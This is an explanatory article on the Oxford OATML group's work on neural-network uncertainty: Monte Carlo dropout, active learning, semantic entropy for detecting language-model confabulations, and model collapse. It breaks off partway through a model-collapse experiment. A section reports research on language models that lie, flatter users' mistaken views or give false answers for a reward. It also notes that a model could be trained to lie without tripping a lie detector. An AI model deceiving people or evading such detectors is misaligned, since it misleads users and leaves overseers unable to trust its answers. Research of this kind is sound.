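# Yarin Gal's OATML group at Oxford: uncertainty, reliability and AI safety

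## The group and its starting point: dropout as a measure of uncertainty

Yarin Gal, a professor of machine learning, leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML) in the University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science. The group mainly studies uncertainty, particularly how to obtain a usable measure of how far to trust each answer from a neural network. It reached its widest readership with two papers in *Nature* in 2024, one on detecting invented answers from language models and one on training models on the output of earlier models.

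Gal took a doctorate at Cambridge between 2012 and 2016 under Zoubin Ghahramani, whose field is probabilistic machine learning, and moved to Oxford in 2017. The group started in 2018, according to Gal's CV. By late 2026 OATML listed 30 members: Gal, five postdocs, 13 doctoral students and 11 associates. The group also does applied science. It built EVE, a model that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease, with the Marks lab at Harvard Medical School. Its members helped to build ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, and others worked on a flood detector for satellites, which launched in 2021 according to OATML's *News* page.

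The method that made Gal's name, Monte Carlo dropout, is older than the group and comes from the Cambridge years.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network that sorts images into classes ends with the softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities adding up to 1. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain why it is a mistake to read a softmax probability of 0.99 as confidence. Far from the training data, the fitted function continues in whatever direction it was going, so the score grows large and the softmax turns it into a probability near 1. The calculation does not depend on whether the training data included inputs of that kind.

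An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each weight (an adjustable number inside the network), while a Bayesian one keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Before training, this distribution is called the prior and is a broad guess, often a bell curve around zero. Training shifts probability towards weights that explain the data, which produces the posterior. The prediction is the average of the outputs of all the possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. The plausible networks give similar outputs where there are plenty of data and different outputs where there are none.

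That disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the example of a weather forecaster. A forecaster who is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50% faces aleatoric uncertainty. A forecaster whose best estimate is 20%, but who has too little data to trust it, faces epistemic uncertainty, and only this second forecaster gains by collecting more records.

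Nobody can compute the exact posterior over millions of weights, so every method in this field approximates it.

### How dropout turns into a posterior

Dropout began as a remedy for over-fitting, the tendency of a network to memorise its training examples. At each training step, the software sets the outputs of a new random set of units to zero, then updates the weights. After training, the network ordinarily runs with every unit on and its weights scaled down to compensate for the extra active units.

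Gal and Ghahramani showed that this routine already solves a Bayesian problem, approximately. The link runs through variational inference, a technique that replaces the unreachable posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it lies as close to the posterior as its form allows. With ω for all the weights, X and Y for the training inputs and outputs, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another), this amounts to minimising

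−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL( q(ω) ‖ p(ω) )

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data. The second is a penalty for straying from the prior p(ω).

Dropout corresponds to a particular choice of q. Each layer has a fixed matrix of weights, and a draw from q is that matrix with each column kept with probability p and set to zero otherwise. Zeroing a column is the same as switching off the unit that feeds it, so a draw from q is a dropout mask. The integral has no convenient solution, but one random draw per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it, and with that estimate the first term becomes the ordinary training loss under dropout. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which practitioners already use and call weight decay. The two objectives therefore match, so training a network with dropout and weight decay also fits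 q.

The original derivation took the target to be a deep Gaussian process, a stack of distributions over functions. *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*, a workshop paper by Gal and Ghahramani from the same year, extended the derivation to Bayesian neural networks of any architecture.

Getting the uncertainty out takes no retraining. Leave dropout on, run the same input through the network T times with a new mask each time, and collect the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a single numerical output:

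mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − (mean)²

The last two terms of the variance are the sample variance of the passes, which measures epistemic uncertainty. The term 1/τ is the noise in the data. The derivation expresses τ in terms of settings the user has already chosen: τ = p l² / (2Nλ), where N is the number of training examples, λ is the weight decay and l is a length-scale that encodes how smooth the user expects the function to be. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

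Their clearest demonstration used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a network on it, then gave it twelve images of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last, and ran each image through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the images it classified as 5, the softmax outputs for the top classes were spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a user who looked at the spread would have sent those images to a person. On ten small regression data sets, dropout also fitted held-out data better, by predictive log-likelihood, than two purpose-built Bayesian methods. Those scores are now out of date, and they were hard to compare even at the time. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) found that papers on four rival methods had taken their comparison figures from a different experimental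 setting, and re-ran the comparisons under a common one.

The method is still in use. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes it as easy to implement and as requiring little computation, which is probably the main reason it has lasted.

### Splitting the entropy and choosing what to label

For classification, entropy separates the two kinds of uncertainty more neatly. It measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. Averaging the probabilities over all passes and taking the entropy of the result gives the total uncertainty. Taking the entropy of each pass first and then averaging gives the expected entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting the expected entropy from the total gives the mutual information between the label and the weights, which represents epistemic uncertainty.

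Suppose there are two classes, and each pass gives a probability for the first. In natural-log units:

| Output of the passes | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.7, half 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The average is 0.5 in every row, so total entropy is the same for all of them. In the top row, each sampled network gives an even chance, as it should for a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7. In the bottom row, each sampled network gives a probability near 0 or 1, and half of them must be wrong. Labelling that image would rule out half of the networks, compared with none for the smudge.

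This is the idea behind BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which other researchers proposed in 2011 and Gal's work applied to deep networks. The method starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool. It scores everything in the pool by mutual information, a person labels the top scorer, the model is retrained, and the process repeats. In 2017 Gal, Riashat Islam and Ghahramani tested it on MNIST in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. Their network reached 5% error with 335 labelled images chosen by BALD, compared with 835 chosen at random. Astronomers used the same method to choose which galaxy images to show human classifiers, as *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes.

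Labelling one image at a time is slow, and labelling the ten highest scorers at once wastes labels when the images are near-copies of each other. BatchBALD, which Andreas Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Gal published in 2019, scores a batch by the mutual information between all its labels jointly and the weights. For two identical images from the bottom row of the table, BALD adds their scores and gets 1.27. The joint score is 0.68, barely more than for one image, because the second label mostly repeats the first. BatchBALD builds its batch greedily, adding whichever image raises the joint score most.

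The joint calculation takes a lot of computation because the number of label combinations multiplies with every image added. Abstracts on OATML's *Bayesian Deep Learning* page describe two later approaches from the group. One kept the single-image scores, which are quick to compute, and added randomness to the selection. It was competitive with methods that needed much more computation. The other, from 2023, changed what the score measures. BALD counts any information about the weights, including information that bears only on inputs nobody will ever ask about. The replacement, expected predictive information gain, counts only information that would change the predictions of interest, and it beat BALD across a range of data sets and models.

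### Does the spread measure what it should?

All of this depends on the spread of the passes behaving like a posterior, and critics have attacked that from several sides.

Ian Osband, then at DeepMind, raised the simplest objection, which is that a posterior should narrow as data accumulate. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved that, with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole data set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average over the data and copies do not change an average. They concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived". One might also reply that in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the weight decay ought to shrink as the data set grows, whereas the lemma holds it fixed.

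A toy case shows why that reply is inadequate. Take a network with one weight, no weight decay and a drop rate of 0.1, trained on points where the input is 1 and the correct output is 1. The error averaged over masks is smallest when the weight is 1. On average, nine passes in ten then give 1 and one gives 0, so the standard deviation is 0.3 however much data there is. This is a serious problem for an agent that explores by trial and error, because it needs to know when it has explored enough.

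Gal had by then accepted the point. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) state that the dropout rate has to fall towards zero as data grow, and they thank Osband for discussions that led to the work. Until then, researchers had trained at several rates and kept the best, which takes a lot of computation for a large vision model and is impossible for an agent whose data arrive continuously. Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed learning the rate along with the weights. The variational objective already allows this, because its penalty term includes the entropy of the dropout coin-flip, which pushes the rate towards 0.5, and the whole penalty is multiplied by 1/N, where N is the number of data points. The penalty therefore keeps the rate high when there are few data, but it weakens as data grow, and the pressure to fit the data then drives the rate down.

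Gradient methods cannot adjust the dropout rate when the mask is made of zeros and ones, so Gal and colleagues used the Concrete distribution to replace it with a smooth mask whose values lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends. They tested this on points from a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic part of the uncertainty shrank, the noise estimate approached 1, and the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. On street scenes, the accuracy score was 67.4, only slightly above the 67.2 reached with a hand-tuned rate. The main benefits there were better calibration (a closer match between stated uncertainty and actual error) and weeks saved on tuning.

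So Concrete Dropout answers the objection as Osband first put it. But Osband and colleagues noted that it comes with no guarantee that the spread shrinks at the right speed, or about the error relative to exact inference. Not everyone has adopted it. The 2026 paper on astronomical spectra reports a grid search in which accuracy was highest for dropout rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5%. The rate also sets the width of the error bars, and there is no particular reason why a rate chosen for accuracy should give the right width.

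A second dispute is over the word "Bayesian". Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, point out that q puts all its probability on a finite set of networks: one matrix of weights and every version of it with some entries zeroed. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks. None of them was the true one, so the true model had probability zero and the divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. Simple bell-curve approximations on the same problem had divergences between about 0.8 and 4.2. They interpret dropout as changing the model, by adding a prior that favours sparse weights, and then fitting the changed model in a non-Bayesian way.

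The zero-probability argument is weaker than it seems, because it would apply equally to any finite set of sampled networks, including samples from the exact posterior. The critique's stronger point is that the positions of the 1,024 networks follow mechanically from zeroing entries of one matrix, so the several peaks in the predictions come from the design and carry no information about what the data leave uncertain. Gal had anticipated some of this critique. Gal's 2016 thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, already relates dropout to models with sparse priors, and Gal and Ghahramani had themselves called their approximating distribution crude. They defended it on the grounds that it worked better than its competitors.

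Dropout did badly as a measure of uncertainty in a recent test. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle of the range. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose posterior they sampled directly. Both reference methods gave wider uncertainty bands in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout band kept roughly the same width everywhere, although the method was meant to show more uncertainty away from the data.

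Gal and Ghahramani had found the opposite on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, where the band did widen beyond the data. But their 2015 networks were much larger, with four or five layers of 1,024 units, compared with two layers of 32 in the main 2025 test. Gal and Ghahramani had also reported that the widening depends on the type of unit, and that with one common type the band stays bounded. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would take further experiments. These results suggest that the spread can track missing data in some architectures, and that users have to check whether it does in theirs.

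In the same test, when Djupskås and colleagues pooled dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the band widened in the gap as it should. The method known as deep ensembles consists simply of pooling separately trained networks. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, mostly at Google, compared the main methods under distribution shift, meaning on data that differ from the training data, such as increasingly blurred or noisy images. Ensembles performed best on most measures, and about five networks were enough, though five take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

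The group responded by looking for ways to estimate uncertainty in a single pass. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Gal and others presented in 2020, keeps a centre for each class in the network's internal feature space and uses distance from the nearest centre as a measure of uncertainty. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), by Jishnu Mukhoti and others in the group, fits a bell curve to each class's features after ordinary training. It uses low density under these curves as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and high softmax entropy as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. Both methods have to guard against what the group calls feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, so distance in feature space cannot distinguish them. They do this by constraining the network to keep distant inputs apart in feature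 space.

### Doubts about the distinction itself

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues argue against the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are two well-defined things. Their paper is *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Freddie Bickford Smith is an associate member of OATML. Gal is not an author, and the formulations the paper criticizes come largely from his own thesis and papers of 2016 and 2017.

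They object that the field uses two words for at least half a dozen quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the process that produced the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would keep after infinite data, and the expected entropy from the table above. These can be equal but generally differ. If every pass gives 0.5, the standard split classes the uncertainty as purely aleatoric, so more data should not help. But a network trained on almost no data could also give 0.5 on every pass, and a few hundred labels might resolve its uncertainty. The split is calculated from the model's current beliefs, so it is unreliable when those beliefs are poor.

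Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting with the decision that the prediction is for. They assign a loss to each combination of action and outcome, and define uncertainty as the loss one expects after choosing the best action given one's beliefs. This uncertainty is the variance if the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the logarithmic score. The reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall with more data, and it depends on which data one would collect and how the model learns from them.

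BALD's mutual information is therefore an estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually go away, and it can be far off. With few data points, the errors were large even in very simple models that allow exact inference and are sure to reach the truth eventually. BALD still chose better training examples than total entropy did. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because it tracks fairly well how much the next label will reveal about the weights, which is what matters when choosing data. They do not claim that this holds in every setting. They are firmer about deployment, where they say that uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign that a model deserves trust and that an outside check against real outcomes is necessary.

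Work on approximations that need little computation continues alongside the criticism. A recent paper by Sergio Calvo Ordoñez, Gal and others, whose abstract is on OATML's *Yarin Gal* page, concerns Bayesian last layers, which keep a distribution over only the final layer's weights and treat the rest of the network as fixed. This is fast, but it understates epistemic uncertainty because it ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers. The paper's method recovers some of that uncertainty using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how the output would respond to small changes in every weight, and projects it onto the features that the last layer already uses. The resulting variance is provably never smaller than that of a standard Bayesian last layer, and the method takes a similar amount of computation to use.

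## Detecting invented answers with semantic entropy

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its entropy (how widely its probability is spread) is easy to compute. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways. When asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". Entropy over word sequences counts these as three different outcomes, so it can be high even when the model consistently gives the same answer.

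The group addresses this by computing entropy over meanings instead. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further in *Nature*.

The group uses semantic entropy to detect confabulations, a narrower category than "hallucination", which usually covers any false or unfounded output. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so they change with details that should not matter, such as the random seed. In one of the group's examples, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the target of the drug sotorasib correctly, as the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly, as G12D.

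### How the score works

The model first answers the same question about ten times, sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. The network stays the same on every run, unlike in Monte Carlo dropout, so only the choice of tokens varies.

The next step groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The test has to run in both directions because "in Lyon" entails "in France", but not the reverse. It also has to take the question into account, since "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5 made these judgements. Because all the answers in a group mean the same thing, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

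The probability of a meaning c, given the question x, is the sum of the probabilities of all the word sequences s that express it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the sequences s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), summed over the meanings c

Ten samples will not cover every possible meaning, so the calculation uses only the groups found and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers look improbable just because they are long. To correct for this, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens instead of adding it up. They say this works in practice but has little theoretical justification.

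Some companies do not let users see their models' token probabilities. A discrete version of semantic entropy works without them, estimating the probability of each meaning as the share of sampled answers in its group.

Suppose ten answers, all worded differently, fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. Their discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Counting each wording as a separate outcome gives ln 10, or about 2.30. That figure would be the same if all ten answers meant the same thing, but semantic entropy would then be 0.

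The result depends on how the answers are grouped. One question in the *Nature* experiments was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put them in different groups and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues also do not try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A request to name any river in Africa would probably get a high score because the sampled answers would differ, even though all of them might be right.

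### The *Nature* experiments

The main experiments used five question sets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and elementary mathematics word problems (SVAMP). Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each. They withheld the reference passages that come with some of these sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. Six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered in single sentences, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4 marked their answers against the reference answers.

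The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy over word sequences averaged 0.691. A third method, which averaged 0.698, shows the model its own sampled answers and uses the probability it gives to the main answer being true. A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict errors averaged 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

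These figures count every wrong answer, including errors that a model repeats each time, which the method was not meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is fair, but the figure for all errors is the relevant one for a user who wants to know whether an answer is right.

A longer text needs more preparation because it makes many claims at once. If a model writes a paragraph about someone twice, it may mention the person's family in one version and career in the other, a difference that doesn't reflect uncertainty about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, which the researchers checked by hand, finding 45 false.

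For each claim, a language model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim. The claim's score was the average over the six questions. This score ranked false claims above true ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of the method that shows the model its own samples. However, that version did slightly better once the system discarded more than the most doubtful 20% of claims. Most errors came from poorly targeted questions.

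### Results on newer models

All of these models date from 2023 and are now several generations old. Three later evaluations cover newer models, though mostly small open ones: *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025), *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026).

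| Evaluation | Models and tasks | AUROC of semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six models of 2023, five question sets | 0.79 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, three question sets | 0.76 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Mistral 7B, the same sets | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, question answering | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Li and colleagues | The same models, mathematics | 0.51 to 0.62 |
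| Villani and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, eight question sets | 0.53 to 0.65 |

Janiak and colleagues mainly criticised how researchers mark answers. Many studies had counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with the reference answer, a rule that penalises long answers whether or not they are true. When GPT-4o-mini did the marking instead, several detectors' scores fell sharply. On one question set with Mistral, the AUROC of perplexity (a measure of how improbable the answer's words were according to the model) fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Semantic entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on the same set and was the most stable method overall. The *Nature* experiments had used GPT-4 as the marker, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to them.

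They also found that wrong answers tend to be longer. When the prompt included a few worked examples, a detector that used only the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. So on these questions, answer length alone gives most of the improvement over guessing that semantic entropy does.

Semantic entropy scored lower in Li and colleagues' study partly because the test was harder. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question, instead of the ten used by Farquhar and colleagues, and included multiple choice and reading comprehension in their question-answering category. But on the same questions, perplexity, which needs only one answer, scored 0.67 to 0.76, higher than semantic entropy on all four models.

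On mathematics, semantic entropy performed close to chance for both Llama models, probably because the answers were worked solutions rather than single sentences. Two correct solutions that take different steps can easily land in different groups. Sampling several answers still seems to be informative in mathematics. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B can solve. Semantic entropy over five answers reached 0.75 on macro F1, an accuracy score that gives both classes equal weight. Self-consistency, which measures how much the five answers agree, reached 0.78, and a version of the model trained to judge its own ability before answering reached 0.80.

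Villani and colleagues found that the discrete version beat the full one on all eight question sets with GPT-4o-mini, so the token probabilities seem to have hurt performance. They also tested kernel language entropy, a 2024 follow-up by Alexander Nikitin, Kossen, Gal and Pekka Marttinen that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of all-or-nothing groups. It beat semantic entropy on all eight sets for both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, as one would expect if cases like the BSkyB dates are common.

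Villani and colleagues proposed their own detector, which combines the average and highest token entropy within a single answer. Across ten models, its ranking did not differ statistically from that of semantic entropy, and it used a fraction of the computation. They built and scored it on the same data, which may slightly inflate its results.

The survey *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) includes GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these tests. The survey describes semantic entropy as a strong signal for ranking answers but a coarse estimate of probability. A user could rely on it to decide which answers to check first, but not to judge how likely a given answer is to be wrong.

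Together, these tests support a more modest claim than the one in *Nature*. The method still beats guessing on short factual questions, but it no longer clearly outperforms scores that need only one answer.

### Errors that do not vary

Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Such errors can come from misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies told in pursuit of a reward. In each case the sampled answers agree, so the entropy is low.

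TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, tests the first of these. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy was higher for wrong answers, as expected, averaging 0.115 compared with 0.060 for right ones. But the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that the AUROC was only 0.58. Classifiers that used the model's internal state scored between 0.77 and 0.92 in the same study.

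A second kind of consistent error arises within a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and checked the claims against the web. Once a model has written a false claim, it continues as if the claim were true, and its token entropy halves within a token. For models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. These later false claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones (10,900 against 2,858).

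We can't work out from a lower average alone how many false claims a given threshold would miss. But the finding does show a weakness in the biography procedure. The prompt for new answers includes the text so far, so an earlier invented claim can steer all the new samples the same way. Leaving that text out might help, though it would then be harder to direct the questions at specific claims.

To estimate how common persistent errors are, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each one with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the questions that a model first got wrong were answered correctly under at least one variant, 36% were answered wrongly under every variant with no sign of doubt, and the remaining 2% were never answered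 correctly but drew at least one expression of doubt. When one of the instructions invited the model to write "I don't know", the persistent errors fell to 4% and the expressions of doubt rose to 32%. Many of the persistent errors were therefore guesses that the models made because the instructions had not given them the option of declining to answer.

Seven detectors that rely on some form of uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors without that invitation and 50% with it. Results varied widely between detectors, and the 50% figure covers only the small number of errors that remained. Kim and colleagues did not test semantic entropy, which varies only the random seed and so would not detect an error that is stable under one wording but disappears under another. Farquhar and colleagues had suggested extending their method by rephrasing the question.

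The two papers define "confabulation" differently, although Gal is an author of both. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for persistent errors, because in medicine it describes false accounts that fill a gap in memory. They call errors that rephrasing can correct "semantic illusions". This nearly reverses the 2024 usage, in which a confabulation is an answer that changes. An answer that is different every time and always wrong would count as a confabulation under both definitions.

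### Reading the uncertainty from inside the model

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing their meanings takes more. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, a paper from Gal's group, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this extra computation. They compute semantic entropy as usual for a set of training questions and label each question as high or low. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers the network computes before producing its output. After training, the probe requires only one run of the model per question. Some of the probes use the hidden state from before the model has written any of its answer. Training doesn't require correct answers, because the probe learns to predict entropy rather than whether an answer is true.

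In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, these probes scored 0.65 to 0.81 on question answering and beat semantic entropy on three of the four models. This is surprising because the probes are trained to imitate semantic entropy. Perhaps a semantic entropy score from five samples is noisy, and training the probes on many questions averages out some of the noise.

Kossen and colleagues argue that training a probe to predict semantic entropy works better than training it directly on whether answers are correct. The benchmark results don't support this. SAPLMA, a probe trained on correctness, scored 0.74 to 0.81 and was ahead on all four models, though only barely on one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report similar evidence in *PARALLAX*. They compared 22 detectors on 12 open models and found that most established ones performed near chance once flaws in the test sets were removed. The consistent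 exceptions were SAPLMA and their own probe, both trained on labelled examples.

But Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe on questions from the same data set, and Farquhar and colleagues had found that trained classifiers were weak when the test questions differed from the training questions. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), which covers English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, suggests that this weakness remains. Classifiers reading the model's internals beat both semantic entropy and another sampling method, but they did poorly when trained on English examples and tested in another language. A probe is probably the better choice for someone with labelled examples from the intended use. Sampling remains the fallback for unfamiliar questions and for models whose internals are inaccessible.

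### Catching lies with unrelated questions

Sampling does not protect against lies, because a model instructed to deceive can give the same false answer every time. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Gal, counts a false answer as a lie only if the model demonstrably has the correct one available. The paper's detector needs no access to the model's internals. After a suspected lie, it sends the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the subject. A simple classifier then predicts from the pattern of replies whether the earlier answer was a lie.

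They trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie about factual questions. It also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on answers that flattered the user's mistaken opinion, and on lies a model told while playing a salesperson. This breadth is surprising, and it suggests that lying shifted the models' later answers in similar ways.

The detector depends entirely on that shift and does not check the suspect statement against anything, so it would miss a lie that left the later replies unchanged. A developer could in principle train a model to lie this way. The detector also cannot catch an honest mistake, because a model that has learned a misconception has no correct answer to hide. The evidence comes from 2023 models, so a user would need to test the detector again before relying on it with current ones.

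## Model collapse: training on the output of earlier models

Text written by language models, including false answers, can end up on the web, where developers collect data to train new models. Ilia Shumailov, Gal and four colleagues studied this loop over many generations and reported in *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) that the models gradually lose information about the original data. They first named the effect "model dementia", then changed it to "model collapse" after readers objected. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024).

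"The Curse of Recursion" distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early model collapse, a model begins to lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, it settles on a distribution that looks little like the original and often has much less variety. When a small image generator was trained on handwritten digits and then on its own output, the twentieth generation drew shapes that looked like a blend of all ten digits.

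Three kinds of error build up over the generations. The main one comes from finite samples, which leave some things out by chance. The second comes from the limited form of the model. A single bell curve, for example, cannot reproduce data with two peaks, however many points there are. On its own, this error does harm only once, because the next generation fits data that a single bell curve produced. The third comes from imperfect training, as optimisation methods and loss functions can favour the wrong solution even with unlimited data.

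### Why variety disappears

Finite samples are enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model records how often each item occurs in its data, then generates a new dataset of the same size by drawing items at random in those proportions. If an item makes up 1% of a dataset of 100, the chance that it is missing from the new dataset is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A model trained on that new dataset would record the item's share as zero, so no later generation could produce it.

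If the item survives the first round, its share keeps changing by chance until a single item fills the whole dataset. The expected change in each round is zero, so the item's expected final share is still 1%. Its actual final share must be either 0 or 100%, so it takes over in 1% of cases and vanishes in the other 99%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

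In the second result, each generation fits a bell curve by estimating the mean and variance from a fixed number of points, then draws the same number of new points from that curve. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, even though the variance estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

This happens because the errors multiply. Each generation's variance is the previous one times a random factor that averages 1. Suppose the factor is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. One of each multiplies the variance by 0.75, and over a long run the two occur about equally often, so the variance typically falls by a quarter every two generations. In a few runs, 1.5 comes up unusually often and the variance becomes enormous, which keeps the average over all runs where it started.

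Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated a similar process 10,000 times, with 100 points per generation and a true variance of 1. The variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in more than 70% after 500. The largest variance after 500 generations exceeded 10,000.

Both of Shumailov and colleagues' results assume that each generation of models is trained only on the newest generated data. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint in the *Nature* article's sentence stating this assumption.

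### The language model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured its performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test text. A model with a perplexity of 34 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

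OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before tuning and 34 after tuning on the real training text. The researchers then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the tuned model write 64 tokens to follow each block. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole sequence five times.

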